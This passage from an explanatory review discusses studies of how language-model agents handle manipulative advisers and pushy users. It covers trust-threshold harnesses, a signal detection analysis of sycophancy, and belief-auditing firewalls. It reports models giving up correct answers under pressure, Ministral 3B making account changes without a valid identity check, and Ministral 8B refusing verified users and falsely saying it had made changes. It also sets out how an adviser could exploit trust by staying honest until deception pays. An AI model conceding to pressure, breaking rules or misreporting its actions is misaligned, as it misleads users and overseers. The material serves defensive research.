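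If the adviser's proposal differs from the model's own choice, the agent follows the adviser only when λ is greater than τ, an estimate of how often the model succeeds alone. Robinson and colleagues compared this rule with warning the agent in its instructions that the recommendation could be helpful or manipulative, and telling it to follow the recommendation only if it thought it correct.

| Protection | Malicious adviser | Helpful adviser |
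|---|---|---|
| None | 30.6% | 91.1% |
| Warning in the instructions | 48.7% | 75.5% |
| Vigilance harness | 66.9% | 73.9% |

The harness recovered 36.4 points when the advice was bad, twice the warning's 18.1. But when the advice was good, the harness lowered scores by 17.2 points and the warning lowered them by 15.6. With good advice and the harness, the models scored 73.9%, barely above the 71.2% they scored with no adviser. This doesn't support Robinson and colleagues' description of the harness as largely retaining the benefit of good advice.

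The loss follows from the formulas. In the shopping and code tasks the agent makes a single decision, so the adviser has only one chance to gain its trust. A favourable rating *v* raises λ from 0.5 to 0.5 + *v*²/4. If τ is 0.7, the agent takes advice it disagrees with only when the rating is above 0.89, and if τ is 0.75 or more, no rating is high enough. With τ fixed at 0.8, which rules out overriding the model's own choice in these tasks, the agents did as well against the malicious adviser as with the tuned harness (68.1% against 66.9%). Most of the protection therefore comes from ignoring advice the agent disagrees with. The ratings help mainly in the code tasks, where the harness with a helpful adviser reached 83%, compared with 67% for the models alone.

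With τ at 0.5, the agent follows an adviser's only proposal whenever it rates that proposal above zero. At this setting, the models succeeded in 55% of the code tasks with a malicious adviser, 12 points below their success rate alone. This suggests that they rated a fair number of harmful proposals favourably, so naive trust can't be the whole explanation.

Over a longer series of decisions, an adviser could exploit the rule by being honest until deception benefits it. Three proposals rated 1 would raise λ to 0.94. If the adviser then made a series of harmful proposals, each rated −0.5, an agent with τ at 0.7 would follow five of them before λ fell below 0.7. The agent would follow them even though the model had just rated each one as harmful, because a rating affects the decision only by changing the level of trust. Refusing any proposal with a negative rating would prevent this. Robinson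 and colleagues tested only advisers whose aim stayed the same throughout.

The rule also bases trust in an adviser on whether its proposals look good to the model. Like other methods that learn trust from the receiver's own expectations, it therefore works badly when those expectations are poor. In Sokoban, where the models were worse at recognising harmful moves, the simple warning worked better than the harness.

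### Sensitivity and bias

An agent that takes less advice of every kind will look safer in any test that uses only bad advice. *Correction or Manipulation?* (Basta, Haghighi and colleagues, 2026) separates this effect from real improvement using signal detection theory, a method from psychology for analysing yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty. In this analysis, when a user challenges a model's answer, the model's confidence that the user is right varies between challenges along a bell curve, with a higher average when the user is right. The model concedes when its confidence passes a threshold.

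Sensitivity is the distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, and measures how well the model tells valid challenges from invalid ones. Bias is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the averages. A negative bias means that the model gives way easily, and a positive one that it is hard to move. Both follow from how often it concedes:

sensitivity = *z*(share of valid challenges it accepts) − *z*(share of invalid challenges it accepts)

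bias = −½ × [ *z*(share of valid) + *z*(share of invalid) ]

The function *z* turns a share into a position on the bell curve, so *z*(50%) is 0, *z*(80%) is 0.84 and *z*(95%) is 1.64.

| Agent | Valid challenges accepted | Invalid challenges accepted | Sensitivity | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 0 |
| Yielding | 95% | 50% | 1.64 | −0.82 |
| Stubborn | 50% | 5% | 1.64 | 0.82 |

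If a test counted only how often an agent gave in to a wrong user, the stubborn agent would score far better than the yielding one, even though both are equally good at telling valid challenges from invalid ones. The best threshold for giving in depends on how often users are right. If nine in ten challenges are valid, the yielding agent decides wrongly 9.5% of the time and the balanced agent 20%, but if only one in ten is valid, the yielding agent is wrong 45.5% of the time.

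Basta and colleagues tested how seven models respond to pressure from simulated users rather than from other agents. They asked each model questions from standard benchmarks several times and kept the questions it always answered the same way. The user then pushed for a wrong answer if the model's answer was right, and for the right answer if it was wrong. In both cases the user used the same wording and gave no argument, only a flat disagreement, a claim of expertise, a repeated demand or a reference to a textbook.

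OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Luna Pro gave up a correct answer in at most 25% of conversations, and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B did so in at least 96%. When the user was right, every model except the GPT-6 pair corrected itself at least 79% of the time, so a developer who measured only willingness to accept corrections would have ranked the two best models last. The GPT-6 models had a sensitivity between 1.5 and 1.8, while DeepSeek-V3.2 and three sizes of Mistral's Ministral 3 stayed below 0.9. Llama conceded so often that its sensitivity could not be estimated reliably. A neutral request to double-check changed only 4% of its correct answers, so its concessions came from the pressure and not from general instability.

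These scores compare a model's behaviour on different questions. The questions it consistently gets wrong tend to be harder than those it consistently gets right, and it might change its answers to them more or less easily for reasons unrelated to the user. The scores describe behaviour on the chosen questions and may not apply to questions where the model is unsure.

### Citations and forceful wording

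Five of the seven models conceded more readily when users cited a textbook than when they flatly disagreed. Citing a textbook also lowered sensitivity in four models, DeepSeek and the three Ministral models. Users named real textbooks when they were right and made-up ones when they were wrong, without saying what the books contained, so a model that recognised the real titles could have used them to discriminate better. An agent without access to a library can't tell a real reference from a fake, and a liar can easily invent one.

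Stronger wording had much less effect. Human raters scored how much pressure each sentence applied, from "I disagree with that" up to claims of being a recognised authority. Only Ministral 14B conceded reliably more often as the pressure rose, and the GPT-6 models conceded less often. When users pressed a model over several turns, it was almost always most likely to concede on the first turn.

Basta and colleagues also tried to improve discrimination by telling three of the models to change an answer only for a specific argument or fact that held up. Insistence, claimed expertise or other people's opinions were reasons to check the answer again but not to change it. Llama's concessions to a wrong user who claimed expertise fell from 97% to 11%, but its concessions to a right user who made the same claim also fell, from 99% to 38%. GPT-6 Luna also became less willing to change its answers,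 whether or not the user was right, and Ministral 3B hardly changed. Only Llama's discrimination improved, partly because it no longer conceded to nearly everyone. Similarly, the warning that Robinson and colleagues tested did almost as much harm with a helpful adviser as it did good with a malicious one.

The instruction may deserve a fairer test. It told the models to respond to arguments, but the simulated users never gave any. A model could only rework the question, and it had already reached the same wrong answer several times. If a mechanic had shown the agent a photograph of the broken gear teeth, the agent would have had something to check.

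### Answers and actions

The same kinds of pressure had very different effects when a model had to act. In a second study, each model played a customer-support agent with a tool for changing an account's email address. Its instructions allowed the change only if a system message reported that the user had passed an identity check. A simulated user, who had passed the check in some cases but not in others, then asked for the change and applied pressure.

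Five of the seven models never made the change without a valid check, in 960 conversations each, and they made it for at least 98% of the users who had passed. Llama, which gave up nearly every correct answer in the first study, was one of the five. How easily a model changes its answers is therefore a poor predictor of whether it will break a rule. The likely reason is that the support agent could settle the matter from the system message instead of relying on the user's word, while a model answering a benchmark question had only its own earlier reasoning to go on.

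The two smallest models failed in different ways. Ministral 3B made the change without a valid check in 58 of 672 conversations, and in 45 of those the user had claimed some authority. Ministral 8B rarely did so, but it refused half of the users who had passed the check and falsely told another fifth that it had made the change. A count of unauthorised changes alone would have missed both faults. The result for the stronger models is reassuring but narrow, because every conversation used one kind of invented scenario, with a clear rule and a trustworthy report of the check. An agent buying a car would seldom have either.

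### Incentives

In these experiments the agent didn't know what the other party stood to gain. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested models that did know, in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?* Their first experiment used a game in which two players guessed the numbers of blue and yellow dots in an image. One player either received advice from the other or secretly saw the other's real answer. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, like people in an earlier study, moved further towards the answer they had secretly seen than towards the advice. They also moved further when the two players shared the reward than when they competed for it. But asking the models to reason step by step made them move further still, more than 60% of the way to the other player's number in three of four cases, compared with about a third of the way for people.

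A second experiment varied the speaker's closeness to the listener and the payment he received for a recommendation, from nothing to $1,000. Wu and colleagues compared the models' judgements with a mathematical account of how a careful listener should reason. It assumes that a speaker weighs what the listener gets, *R*ₗ, against what he gets himself, *R*ₛ:

joint reward = *b* × *R*ₗ + (1 − *b*) × *R*ₛ

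The weight *b* is the speaker's benevolence, from 0 if he cares only about himself to 1 if he cares only about the listener. Suppose a mechanic can recommend a repair that would waste £300 of the buyer's money and earn him £100. The joint reward is 100 − 400*b*, so recommending the repair is worthwhile to him only if *b* is below 0.25. If he would earn £1,000, that threshold rises to about 0.77. A larger commission therefore makes his recommendation weaker evidence that the repair is worth having, unless the buyer has strong reason to think he cares about her.

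In simple invented scenarios about finance, property and medicine, models without a separate reasoning stage came close to this standard. Their judgements correlated with it at more than 0.78 and with people's judgements at more than 0.9. Models built to reason at length did less well, correlating with the standard at 0.32 to 0.72. When Wu and colleagues gave models 300 sponsored segments from YouTube videos, the correlation fell below 0.2. It rose substantially when the instructions reminded the models to consider the speaker's intentions and incentives.

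Wu and colleagues think the other detail in the adverts partly distracted the models from who was speaking and why. This fits the later results of Robinson and colleagues, who tested newer models. Those models also judged a proposal sensibly when asked about it in isolation, but badly when it came with arguments in the middle of a task. The first two experiments by Wu and colleagues clearly stated the speaker's motives, so they show that models can use such information but not that they will look for it.

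### When several agents listen to one liar

A majority vote can withstand a minority of dishonest agents, assuming the honest ones vote for what they would have found by themselves. Suppose seven honest agents vote on which listing to buy, each succeeding as often as the average in Robinson and colleagues' tests, and their mistakes are independent. With no adviser, at least four of them choose the best listing 89% of the time. If one malicious adviser, who has no vote, writes to all seven beforehand, that falls to 13%.

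Seven copies of one model would probably make the same mistakes. If so, the vote adds nothing and success falls from about 71% to 31%. Collecting the votes before any messages arrive would prevent the damage, but it would also block helpful advice.

Better reasoning doesn't obviously solve this problem. Basta and colleagues cite work by Jiaming Qu, Lucheng Fu and Yibo Hu on how models conform to others' answers. In that work, step-by-step reasoning and reflection reduced harmful changes of answer only by also blocking valid corrections.

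Agents can also mistake repetition for support. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an online auction in which a seller controls a group of agents that bid and comment to make demand look strong. Agents that write to a shared memory can mislead themselves in the same way, because an early error stored there can later look like confirmation.

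### Auditing belief updates

Li and colleagues propose that an agent should keep its beliefs in an explicit record, separate from the language model, so that a person or program can inspect how each one changed. By a belief they mean a commitment that the system stores and acts on, and they don't claim that a language model believes things as people do. Each entry in the record holds five items:

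- how strongly the agent holds the belief
- how uncertain it is
- the evidence behind it
- the reliability of the source
- how easily someone could manipulate the belief, for example by flattery

A language model translates each incoming message into proposed changes to the record. A filter, the "cognitive firewall", then blocks any large change that has little evidence behind it and works mainly through an easily manipulated belief. In one example, a user worries about a risky investment, and an assistant replies that visionary leaders see such risk as the price of success. The filter would check whether evidence supports the claim, and whether a neutral paraphrase would have changed the user's mind as much.

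The record also gives agreement among agents a weight between 0 and 1, which falls if the sources aren't independent, offer little evidence, seem to be coordinating, or all belong to one cluster of agents. These are the right things to check for the buyer whose two mechanics agree. Li and colleagues also handle a form of deception that a single reliability score misses. In the party game Werewolf, where hidden wolves try to avoid the other players' votes, one wolf may accuse another to win the villagers' trust. Because the record stores evidence and source reliability separately, the villagers can accept the accusation without trusting the accuser.

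The proposal is difficult to carry out. A language model has to extract the claims and judge the evidence, so it can make the same mistakes that the record is meant to catch. Accomplices also try to hide their coordination, which makes it hard to tell whether sources are independent. The filter targets emotional or slanted messages, but a paid mechanic's lie about an old gearbox may be calm and plausible. In that case, the record's usefulness depends on how accurately it estimates his reliability.

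The supporting evidence is preliminary. Li and colleagues ran simulations in which explicit records reduced the success of manipulation, but they chose the random processes that governed how simulated beliefs changed, so the results mostly reflect their assumptions. They also tested a prototype on 1,013 cases about deception involving images. A second language model judged 68% of a model's responses unsafe without the prototype and 8% with it. The prototype wrongly blocked 1% of harmless cases. In 400 cases of attacks through an agent's tools and memory, the unprotected agent chose the attacker's tool in only 26 (6.5%), and the protected agent never did. Neither test measured whether the stored beliefs became more accurate.

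Keeping such records about people can also be dangerous. A system that scores how easily someone could sway each of a user's beliefs would be useful to anyone trying to sway them, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that platforms could misuse it.

A record of evidence would be most useful after an agent discovers a lie. Like the labels in de Kleer's truth maintenance system, it would let the agent find every conclusion that depended on the liar's claims. Robinson, Basta and Wu and their colleagues did not test whether models can do this without such a record. They measured how a model responds to a claim, but did not reveal the lie to a model that had accepted it and then check which conclusions the model still used. The vigilance harness would not help with this, because it stores only one number for trust in the adviser.
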